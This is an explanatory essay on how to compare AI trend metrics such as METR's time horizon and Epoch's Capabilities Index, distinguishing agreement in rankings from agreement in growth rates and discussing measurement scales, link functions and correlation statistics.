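# Agreement in levels and agreement in growth rates as tests of AI trend metrics

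## What agreement in levels and agreement in growth rates mean

An AI trend metric is a number that researchers compute for successive AI models and plot against the models' release dates to see how fast AI is improving. Two metrics that often come up in arguments about AI progress are the time horizon, from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Two metrics can agree about which models are better without agreeing about how quickly models are improving, so when both rise, one does not necessarily confirm the rate of improvement shown by the other.

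Suppose a developer releases four models, six months apart, and each is scored on two metrics. The first model scores 1 on both. Scores on metric A then double every 6 months, while scores on metric B double every 12 months.

| Months after the first release | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 18 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 36, if both trends continue | 64 | 8 |

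Metrics A and B rank the four models in the same order, but three years after the first release A has grown 64-fold and B 8-fold. A reaches a value of 64 in three years, while B takes six. Comparing the rankings could not have revealed this difference, because any two metrics that rise with every release rank the releases in the same order.

The usual statistics of agreement don't detect a difference in growth rates either. Spearman's correlation compares only the ranks, and equals 1 whenever two metrics put the models in the same order. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the paired values lie to a straight line, however steep or shallow that line is. For the four models above, Spearman's correlation is exactly 1 and Pearson's is 0.99. On logarithms, Pearson's is also exactly 1, because the logarithm of B is always half the logarithm of A. This factor of one half is the whole difference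 between their growth rates, and neither coefficient depends on it.

Real disputes take this shape. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of real research task that models complete inside OpenAI, at 80% success, grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Both series go up; the quarrel is over how fast. (About four months of data from one company is a thin basis for a growth rate, so the quarrel is not settled.)

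### Level, growth rate, acceleration

A model's *level* is the value that a metric gives it at one time, and its *rank* is its place when the metric sorts the models from best to worst. Two metrics agree in levels in the loose sense if they rank the models in the same order, and in the strict sense if they give the models matching values. Metrics A and B agree in the loose sense, but in the strict sense they agree only about the first model.

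The *growth rate*, or slope, is the change in the metric per unit of time on a stated scale (stated, because a series can be straight on one scale and curved on another). For a quantity that grows exponentially the natural scale is logarithmic. If the value is $y_0$ at the start and doubles every $T$ months, then after $t$ months

$$y(t) = y_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}, \qquad \log_2 y(t) = \log_2 y_0 + \frac{t}{T}.$$

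On the logarithmic scale this is a straight line with slope $1/T$, where $T$ is the *doubling time*. Metric A doubles twice a year and metric B doubles once. The starting value $y_0$ sets the height of the line but doesn't affect its slope, so two metrics can differ tenfold in level at every date and still have the same doubling time.

*Acceleration* is a rise in the growth rate on a stated scale. Metric A gains 1, then 2, then 4, so it accelerates on an ordinary axis but grows at a constant rate on the logarithmic axis. If its doubling time fell from 6 months to 4, it would accelerate on the logarithmic axis too.

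### How METR gets a time horizon

METR's metric measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled human needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that take humans from seconds to many hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where no usable times existed, researchers estimated the length. In the later suite of 228 tasks, 29% have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

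Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program scores every run as a success or a failure. Longer tasks fail more often. METR summarises the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $\beta$ controls how sharply the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the number METR wants to estimate. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half.

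For a hypothetical model with $h$ = 60 minutes and $\beta$ = 0.6, the curve gives a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task, about 35% on a two-hour task and about 65% on a half-hour task. The model's 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance, which is about 12 minutes.

METR estimates the horizons without using release dates. It then plots each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, usually for the frontier series, the models that each set a new best score on release. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the exponential growth is an empirical finding, because nothing in the statistical model of success and failure requires the horizons to grow exponentially.

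METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a two-hour horizon measure the difficulty of the task, not how long a model can work unattended. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

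The 228-task suite also has few tasks long enough to test the best recent models, and METR marked its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A comparison that uses METR's horizons therefore has to state which version of the suite they come from.

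### How Epoch fits its index

The ECI starts from a different difficulty. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a score, separates models only while they are neither hopeless at it nor close to perfect. Models pass through that window quickly, so a single benchmark rarely covers enough years to show a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale with the equation

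$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big).$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise with capability. (This slope is unrelated to the growth rate over time.) A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model one unit above the difficulty should score 73% if the slope is 1 and 88% if the slope is 2. The logistic curve is the *link function*, the function assumed to convert the gap between capability and difficulty into a score.

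None of the three quantities is observable, so Ho and colleagues estimated all of them at once from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, adjusting the estimates until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones. This is feasible because different models have taken some of the same benchmarks. If one model has taken an old benchmark and an intermediate one, and a later model has taken the intermediate one and a new hard one, their scores on the intermediate benchmark allow the two models to be compared.

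The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit, so both have to be chosen. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every benchmark slope. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead chose a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has no maximum and requires at least four benchmark results per model. Old scores can shift slightly when new data are added to the fit.

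A growth rate in ECI points per year means nothing by itself, though a change in that rate can be meaningful. Comparing the growth rate with a doubling time requires a *conversion rate*, the number of ECI points that correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. Epoch estimated it at roughly 5 points when the index launched.

METR's and Epoch's metrics are both based on item response models, which statisticians developed to place test-takers' ability and test items' difficulty on one scale. Neither uses release dates in the fit. They differ mainly in that METR bases difficulty on human working time, while Epoch infers it from the models' own results. Nguyen and Fithian explain that doing without an outside measure of difficulty lets Epoch combine many more benchmarks but makes its index harder to interpret.

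### Two kinds of validity

Psychologists were comparing indirect measures long before AI researchers were, and two of their terms apply here. *Convergent validity* is the evidence that a measure agrees with a different measure of the same thing. The term goes back to Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), which insisted that the measures be different. Agreement between methods with little in common is much better evidence than agreement between nearly identical methods, which shows only that the method is repeatable. When the methods are similar, a high correlation may come from the shared method and not from the thing measured.

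*Predictive validity* is evidence that a measure forecasts later results it was not fitted to. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes it from concurrent validity by timing. A study tests predictive validity if the investigator obtains the outcome after giving the test, and concurrent validity if the investigator obtains both at about the same time.

Either kind of validity can be assessed for a ranking, a growth rate or an acceleration, and evidence that one of these is valid is not evidence that the others are.

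A convergent check of levels tests whether the horizon and the ECI place the same models similarly. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models METR had measured, kept the rest for validation, and reported an $R^2$ of 0.85 ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that a line fitted on the other accounts for). They chose the 60% at random rather than by date, so the exercise tests whether the two metrics agree across models, not whether one forecasts later values of the other. A predictive check of levels would test whether today's ECI scores correctly order the same models on a benchmark released next year.

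For a growth rate, the convergent test is whether both metrics, once their units are converted, imply the same speed over the same period. The predictive test is whether a line fitted to earlier models passes through later ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, runs a predictive test by fitting METR's trend only to frontier models from before what it calls the coding-agent break, then comparing the predictions with the results for models that METR measured later. The paper notes that such a check shows how well the earlier trend tracked later benchmark results but cannot validate the future path.

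Acceleration is the most demanding of the three because it needs two growth rates and the difference between them. For example, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to a METR review of Anthropic's internal data, the company's own benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Convergent evidence would be a similar speed-up on an index built from other kinds of work. This matters here because METR cautions that Anthropic's index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real gain. Predictive evidence would be later models that fall on the steeper trend line.

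Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives a reason to expect rankings to pass these tests more easily than rates. Order survives almost any distortion that keeps better models above worse ones, but the size of differences and the speed of change survive only if the measurement tracks the thing of interest extremely closely. He also suspects that the 2024 speed-up in both the horizon and the ECI comes from one artefact that the two share. This applies Campbell and Fiske's worry about common methods to acceleration.

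### The four cases

Levels and growth rates can each agree or disagree, which gives four possible outcomes. In this table, "levels agree" has the loose sense that the models come in the same order.

| Levels | Growth rates | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | Over the period compared, either metric can stand in for the other, both for ranking models and for describing the pace. |
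| Agree | Differ | Either metric will do for picking the better model, but a forecast depends on which one the forecaster extends. |
| Differ | Agree | The pace holds on both metrics, but the choice between particular models depends on the metric. |
| Differ | Differ | Neither metric supports the other; they may measure different things, or one may be faulty. |

Metrics A and B fall in the second row. The third row is plausible because models from different developers have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A coding metric and an image metric could easily rank two models from the same month differently and still show the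 same yearly improvement at the frontier.

The second row covers fewer cases if agreement in levels is meant in the strict sense. If two metrics give every model matching values throughout a period, their growth rates over that period must also match. A match at a single date doesn't guarantee this. A and B gave the first model exactly the same value, but their growth rates differ.

The third row, by contrast, becomes common. METR's 50% and 80% horizons belong in it. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, but the doubling times were 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. Dividing every horizon by 5 lowers the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

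The same arithmetic explains why a growth rate can be better established than any of the levels it comes from. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the humans' failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis could not test for one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short by a larger factor than the times for easy ones, and an error that grows with task length does change the estimated growth rate.

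## Stating the trend claim and choosing the scale

An error that grows with task length alters a growth rate because it stretches one part of the scale more than another. A change of scale can do the same even when every measurement is accurate. On a linear axis, METR's time horizon grows exponentially, while Epoch's index rises in roughly straight lines. If both are read as measures of "AI capability", they give incompatible accounts of how it grows. Lewis, in his essay on y-axes, argues that the two charts are essentially the same chart with different vertical axes. If he is right, nobody can say whether AI progress is exponential or linear without naming a scale.

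### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual vocabulary for scales comes from psychology. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and its members ended about as divided as they began. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, suggested asking which changes to the numbers would leave them as useful as before. Numbers that allow fewer such changes carry more information.

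On an *ordinal* scale, only the order of the values matters. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means only that the mineral is harder. Any increasing transformation (a function that keeps larger values larger) gives an equally good ordinal scale.

On an *interval* scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero and the unit are conventions. Celsius and Fahrenheit are examples. If water warms from 10°C to 20°C and then to 40°C (50°F, 68°F and 104°F), the second rise is twice the first on both scales. Ratios of the temperatures themselves differ between the scales, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on either. The only changes that preserve an interval scale have the form $x' = ax + b$, with $a$ positive.

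A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, and its values can be rescaled only by multiplying them by a positive constant. Kelvin is a ratio scale. The water warms from 283 to 293 kelvins, so it is about 3.5% hotter at 20°C than at 10°C. Lengths of time also form a ratio scale, while calendar dates form an interval scale, so the horizontal axis of a trend chart poses no problem.

Stevens's quick test is that values do not form an interval scale if squaring them would leave them as useful as before. Squaring 10, 20 and 40 gives 100, 400 and 1,600, which makes the second rise four times the first instead of twice. A thermometer relabelled this way would still distinguish hot from cold but would give the wrong amount of warming.

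Test scores are hard to classify. A version of Stevens's 1959 table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw scores as ordinal, and standard scores as interval with a question mark. Stevens accepted that psychologists routinely average ordinal scores and often learn something from it, with an error that depends on how unequal the intervals are. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to statistical software's use of the typology as a guide, and argue that people who use the typology never dealt with the classical criticisms of it. Judging a trend claim requires only a modest part of Stevens's idea, which is to check whether the conclusion would change if somebody else had chosen equally defensible numbers.

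The type of a scale also depends on what the numbers measure. Minutes form a ratio scale of human working time, but nobody has shown that they form even an interval scale of AI capability.

### Why identical rankings leave the speed open

Let $X$ be one metric and let a second metric be $Y = f(X)$, where $f$ is a smooth increasing function. Whenever one model beats another on $X$ it also beats it on $Y$, so the two rankings match exactly. The chain rule gives the speed and the acceleration of $Y$:

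$$\frac{dY}{dt} = f'(X)\,\frac{dX}{dt}, \qquad \frac{d^2Y}{dt^2} = f'(X)\,\frac{d^2X}{dt^2} + f''(X)\left(\frac{dX}{dt}\right)^2.$$

The speed of $Y$ is the speed of $X$ times $f'(X)$, the steepness of $f$ at the current level. Matching rankings imply that $f$ is increasing but don't determine how steep it is, so they don't determine the speed of $Y$. The acceleration of $Y$ has an extra term containing $f''$, the curvature of $f$. This term is positive where $f$ curves upwards and negative where it curves downwards, however $X$ is changing.

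Suppose $X$ rises by 1 a year. Let one metric be $Y = 2^X$ and another be $Z = 100(1 - 2^{-X})$, a score that saturates at 100.

| Year | $X$ | $Y = 2^X$ | $Z = 100(1-2^{-X})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 75 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 93.8 |

All three metrics rank the five yearly models in the same order. On $X$ progress is steady, on $Y$ each year's gain is double the previous year's, and on $Z$ it is half. Depending on the metric, a commentator could write "steady progress", "explosive progress" or "progress is hitting a wall" about the same models.

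An increasing transformation of a metric can even turn a slowing trend into an accelerating one. If $X = \sqrt{t}$, progress on $X$ keeps slowing down, but progress on $Y = X^4 = t^2$ keeps speeding up.

Only a linear $f$ avoids these problems. When $Y = aX + b$, the steepness is the constant $a$ and the curvature is zero. Converting from $X$ to $Y$ multiplies every speed by $a$, so a speed that doubles on $X$ also doubles on $Y$, and an acceleration on one is an acceleration on the other.

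### Where the ECI's intervals come from

Lewis objects that the ECI's intervals come from the link function, the assumed curve between capability and score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve implies a capability gain of 2 units between scores of 50% and 88%, and another 1.9 between 88% and 98%. With a *clipped linear* link, the score rises in a straight line with capability and stays flat once it reaches 0 or 100%. The same step from 88% to 98% is then only about a quarter as large as the step from 50% to 88%.

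Ho and colleagues fitted both curves and found no decisive difference. The $R^2$ was 0.8641 for the logistic link and 0.8683 for the clipped linear link, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points for each. AIC and BIC, which reward good fit and penalise extra parameters, were better for the logistic link by 18 points. That is a clear difference by the usual rules of thumb, but the clipped linear link had a slightly higher $R^2$, so it would be unwise to base an interval scale on the AIC and BIC result.

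The choice between these two links may not matter much in practice, because a model that scores 98% on one benchmark scores in the middle of the range on another, where the two curves nearly coincide. Lewis concedes that the overall shape of Epoch's chart would look much the same with another reasonable link.

He has a more serious objection to the assumption that the link has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from a shift and a stretch. If each benchmark $b$ instead has its own increasing curve $F_b$, a model with capability $C$ scores $F_b(C)$. For any increasing function $g$, relabeling every capability as $C' = g(C)$ and redrawing each curve as $F_b(g^{-1}(C'))$ leaves every predicted score unchanged. Without a common shape, the scores therefore determine only the order of the models. Epoch gets the intervals between them by requiring every curve to be logistic in the same $C$.

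Data can test this requirement, because the curves would generally stop being logistic after a non-linear relabelling, and enough good data would show the misfit. Data did settle the matter in chess, where the people who maintain the ratings replaced a normal curve with a logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. Lewis thinks that AI benchmark scores near 0 and 100% are too noisy to settle it in the same way, and the near-tie that Ho and colleagues found is consistent with that.

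Benchmark designers try to write questions that separate current models from one another, so the tests change along with the models. If new benchmarks covered increasingly narrow ranges of ability, a real slowdown might look like steady progress. The fitted slopes are meant to correct for this, but they do so reliably only if the common-shape assumption holds.

### Time horizon and raw score

Lewis finds a similar dependence in METR's metric. The logarithm of a model's 50% horizon is nearly a linear function of its raw score, the share of METR's tasks that the model completes. The horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6 percentage points of raw score. If the raw score rises linearly over a series of models, the horizon therefore rises exponentially.

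The composition of the task suite helps explain this. Suppose the tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of their length, and a model succeeds on most tasks shorter than its horizon and fails on most longer ones. Each doubling of the horizon then brings the same number of new tasks within reach. At 6 points per doubling, the whole suite would span about 17 doublings, such as from one second to about 29 hours, which is close to the range of METR's tasks.

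The exponential trend is not an artefact, because METR timed people on the tasks independently of how the models did, and the times could have had no orderly relation to the models' successes. Lewis accepts that the relation is an empirical finding, but he claims that it reflects something about people: the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, and a less able person needs a constant multiple of a more able person's time. He cites psychometric research in which completion times vary on a roughly logarithmic scale. On this reading, a steady gain in ability appears as an exponential gain in minutes.

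He also tries the alternative, that capability is proportional to the horizon itself. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor Opus 4.6 had 719. On this scale, the 426-minute step between them would be a larger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Part of this is measurement noise, since the uncertainty is wide for horizons that long, and on the 80% horizon the step is only about 40% as large as everything before it. But any exponential produces such comparisons, because the gain over any period longer than one doubling time exceeds the earlier total.

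This is a good argument against reading minutes as units of capability, but not against the claims that the horizon grew by 426 minutes or that it doubles at a constant rate, because those claims are about working time. Lewis acknowledges that time may be what matters and that intuition may compress large differences, as the eye does with brightness.

### Is the ECI linear in anything?

In its published notes on the ECI, Epoch AI defends the scale as linear. It says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Other quantities of interest may not change linearly with ECI points. Epoch treats a relative change in the slope as a sign of faster or slower progress.

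There is one sense in which this is simply correct. If $p$ is a model's expected score on benchmark $b$, the equation behind the index can be rearranged as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b).$$

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of success. If the growth rate of $C_m$ doubles, the log-odds rise twice as fast on every benchmark, whatever its slope $\alpha_b$. So a change in the ECI's slope has a definite meaning within the model, and that meaning doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero or unit.

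Whether the index is linear in impressiveness depends on people's judgements, and the evidence about those is discouraging. In a version of the fit that includes older models, Ho and colleagues put the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about 1, yet many people were less impressed by the later jump. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that jump feel smaller, or that sparse data made the estimates for early models unreliable. Lewis argues instead that the intervals were products of the modelling assumptions, so there was no reason to expect them to match anyone's impressions. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but Epoch's claim about impressiveness needs evidence beyond the fit itself.

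No one can test whether an index is linear in capability until someone defines a unit of capability. But we can calculate how distorted the scale would have to be to overturn a given claim. Suppose an index rises 10 points a year from 120 to 140 and 20 points a year after that. If the underlying progress was steady, a point above 140 must represent only half as much progress as a point below it. A sceptic who believes this should be able to explain what causes so large a distortion. If the slope had risen only from 10 points a year to 11, each later point would need to represent just 9% less progress, and no one knows the ECI's intervals precisely enough to rule that out.

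So Epoch's rule is reasonable for large changes in slope but too lenient for small ones. Lewis concludes that the scale is fixed only up to an increasing transformation. I think this conclusion is stronger than is needed in practice, and he partly concedes this, since he agrees that capability is closer to linear in ECI than in ECI to the power of 250.

### Metrics with natural units

One way to avoid the dispute is to choose a metric whose unit means something outside the test. If a new model gains 20 percentage points on a benchmark of 300 assorted problems, it has solved 60 more of them. It may be much better at mathematics, or the 60 problems may all have depended on one skill that earlier models lacked. The size of the jump depends on how many problems of each kind the designers included, and they could reasonably have included more or fewer. Averaging many such benchmarks helps only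 if their distortions are independent, which is doubtful when the designers all aim at the same models.

No benchmark designer chose the units of human working time, money earned by an AI agent, or the percentage by which AI assistance speeds up a person's work. A doubling of any of these quantities means the same thing at the bottom of the scale as at the top. By this argument, METR's time horizon, which is measured in human working time, is a better basis for a growth rate than a benchmark percentage score.

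Even a trend measured in a natural unit settles only claims about that unit. Lewis points out that horizons rose from roughly one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers went from about −20% to about +20%, with many caveats. Someone who cares about productivity would learn little from the doubling time alone. For this reason, Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option, although they lag behind the models and are affected by much besides capability.

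The same limit applies to games. A chess rating can be converted into a strength on a ratio scale, where doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. This works as a measure of skill because being good at chess is very nearly the same as winning at chess. Mathematical ability is less closely tied to answering test questions correctly, so doubling the odds of a correct answer does not make anyone twice as good at mathematics.

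### What happened with school tests

Education researchers faced this problem decades before AI researchers. Kindergartners and third-graders can't usefully take the same reading test, so testers use *vertical scaling*, which joins tests of different difficulty into one scale that spans several school years. Lewis calls this the closest human counterpart to the ECI, and notes that different ways of joining the tests can make children's progress appear to speed up or slow down with age.

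In the best-known example, Fryer and Levitt reported in *The Black-White Test Score Gap Through Third Grade* that Black children in the United States lost an average of 0.10 standard deviations a year relative to other children over the first four years of school. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, Bond and Lang (2013) asked how much of such a trend would remain on a different scale.

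They begin with a toy case in which a test sorts pupils into four levels, a, b, c and d. Two Black pupils are at levels a and c, and two white pupils are at b and c. A year later every pupil has moved up one level, so the Black pupils are at b and d and the white pupils are at c and d. If the levels count as 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, the gap between the group averages is half a point in both years. If b and c are almost equal in value, the gap nearly disappears in the second year. If instead a is close to b and c is close to d, there is almost no gap at first and a large one a year later. All three scales put the levels in the same order.

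Bond and Lang then did this with real reading scores, including those of 11,414 children in a national survey that followed pupils from kindergarten. On the survey's own scale, the gap grew from 0.4 standard deviations at entry to about 0.75 by the end of third grade. They searched flexible increasing transformations of the scores for those that made the gap grow most and least. Depending on the transformation, the gap grew by anywhere from 0 to 0.6 standard deviations between kindergarten and third grade. They concluded that all of the growth up to first grade, and a good part of the growth from first to third, probably came from scaling decisions.

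Some scales at the extremes of such a search are odd, so Bond and Lang also looked for scales on which early scores best predicted later ones. Most of those still showed the gap widening by third grade, though one showed no growth at all. Requiring the scale to predict something narrows the range of answers but still leaves more than one. Their follow-up, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each score with a natural unit, the average schooling that pupils with that score eventually completed. On this scale, after a correction for measurement error, the gap was large and roughly constant.

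The ECI is based on less data than these surveys were. School testers may have hundreds of questions answered by thousands of pupils, whereas Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, with most models tested on a minority of the benchmarks. The kindergarten survey shared one weakness with the ECI. Its comparison across years depended heavily on how the scale was joined, because about 95% of the entry scores were lower than the lowest score in third grade.

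### Which claims survive a change of scale

Some trend claims don't need an interval scale. If a metric reaches a certain level in March, every increasing transformation of it reaches the corresponding level in March too. The time one developer takes to match another's model is therefore the same under every such transformation.

| Claim | Changes of scale that leave it true |
|---|---|
| The June model is better than the January model. | Any increasing transformation |
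| Developer B matched A's January model eight months later. | Any increasing transformation |
| Progress was twice as fast this year as last year. | Only $aX + b$ |
| The trend is a straight line and will reach the target in 2028. | Only $aX + b$ |
| The metric doubles every six months. | Only multiplication by a constant |

Extrapolations are among the claims that need an interval scale. Suppose a time horizon rises from 60 minutes to 120 in a year. Two forecasters who agree on both measurements can still disagree about when it will reach 480 minutes. One who extends a straight line on a linear axis predicts six more years, while one who extends a straight line on a logarithmic axis predicts two.

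No row of the table is enough to support a claim about consequences, such as that AI will soon do a month of a programmer's work. The claim also has to use a unit that matters to the person asking, and someone has to show that the metric tracks that unit.

### Writing the claim down

Before comparing two growth rates, it helps to write each claim out with four things in it.

1. The quantity. Name the metric and its version, and for a time horizon the success rate. Say whether the claim concerns the metric itself or something it stands for, such as productivity.
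2. The scale. Give the unit and say whether the growth rate refers to the values or to their logarithms. Then try Stevens's test: square the values, or take logarithms, and see whether the claim changes. If it does, the choice of scale needs a reason.
3. The period. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year in data from 2023 onwards, but by 0.42 when they included earlier models.
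4. The set of models. A frontier series leaves out the small, cheap models that developers release alongside their best ones, so its growth rate can differ from that of all releases.

The claim "AI capabilities are improving steadily" doesn't specify a period, a set of models, a rate or a scale. A testable version would be that from 2023 to 2025, the scores of models that set a new high on release rose by about 0.55 units a year on the scale that Ho and colleagues anchored to WinoGrande.

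## Checking agreement in levels, and what it leaves untested

Once two trend claims specify their quantity, scale, period and set of models, levels are the easiest thing to compare. The comparison is useful because two metrics that rank models very differently probably don't measure the same thing. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, since almost any two metrics of AI capability will correlate highly if the models span enough years. A careful check has four steps: matching the models, computing the correlations, repeating them for models released close together, and repeating them after removing the time trend.

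### Matching the models

Two metrics can list scores under the same model name even though the scores come from different models. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. Ho and colleagues score them at 1.81 and 1.97, a gap equal to three to four months of frontier progress at the rate they estimate. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, Anthropic's in-house version of the index at first mistakenly gave the anchor value of 130 to the October model instead of the June one.

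The settings have to match too, because many recent models can run at several levels of reasoning effort. The version of the metric also has to match. METR's horizons come from an older task suite, TH1, and a newer one, TH1.1, and METR (2026) did not re-estimate the horizons of the models from before 2023 on TH1.1.

Published scores allow a small worked example. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and lists horizons for ten models. Ho and colleagues list capability scores for 17 well-known models. Four models appear on both lists in the same version. GPT-4 is also on both, but one list has the March 2023 version and the other has the June 2023 version.

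| Model | Release month | Capability score | WeirdML horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (versions differ) | June 2023 | 1.60 | 24 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.67 | 1.1 hours |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 1.9 hours |
| o4-mini, high effort | April 2025 | 2.47 | 8.4 hours |
| GPT-5, high effort | August 2025 | 2.65 | 14.5 hours |

### Computing the correlations

Both metrics put these five models in the same order, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1. Pearson's correlation between the capability score and the logarithm of the horizon is 0.97. The rank correlation is worth computing first because taking logarithms doesn't change it. Epoch AI uses rank correlations to compare benchmarks for a similar reason. It expects the relationship between two benchmarks to be curved, partly because scores level off near their maximum.

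Some studies instead report Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that the two metrics order the same way minus the share they order differently. A tau of 0.5 means that the metrics agree on three pairs in four. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, compared more than 40 benchmarks and found that Pearson's correlation was about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau for the same data. A rule such as "above 0.8 counts as agreement" is therefore much stricter for tau than for Pearson's.

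All of these statistics are unstable when there are few models. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of language models in European languages, compares its ranking of five models with four other benchmarks and gets taus of 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.00. Five models make only ten pairs, so reversing one pair moves tau by 0.2, and the paper rightly calls its figures descriptive rather than significant. Perlitz and colleagues found that the tau between two popular chatbot benchmarks, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models they included. They recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range.

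When two metrics share a unit, comparing the values themselves is also useful, because a correlation coefficient does not show how far apart they are. For example, the WeirdML horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is 37.7 hours, about three times the 719 minutes (about 12 hours) that METR measured for the same model.

### The published correlations

Epoch AI computed rank correlations for every pair among 17 benchmarks, each pair having at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (In describing its method, Epoch lists 15 benchmarks instead of 17 and swaps the last two figures, but it confirms in its newsletter that 0.79 is the figure within categories.) Epoch says it combines benchmarks into one index because models that are good at mathematics tend to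 be good at coding too.

Epoch also warns that the range of release dates affects these numbers. METR's horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. A benchmark's place in a ranking of correlations may therefore depend partly on how many years of releases it covers.

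Ho and colleagues reported an $R^2$ of 0.85 between capability score and the logarithm of time horizon. The correlation coefficient is the square root of that, about 0.92. Quoting the result as "a correlation of 0.85 with time horizon" gets the statistic wrong and omits the log scale.

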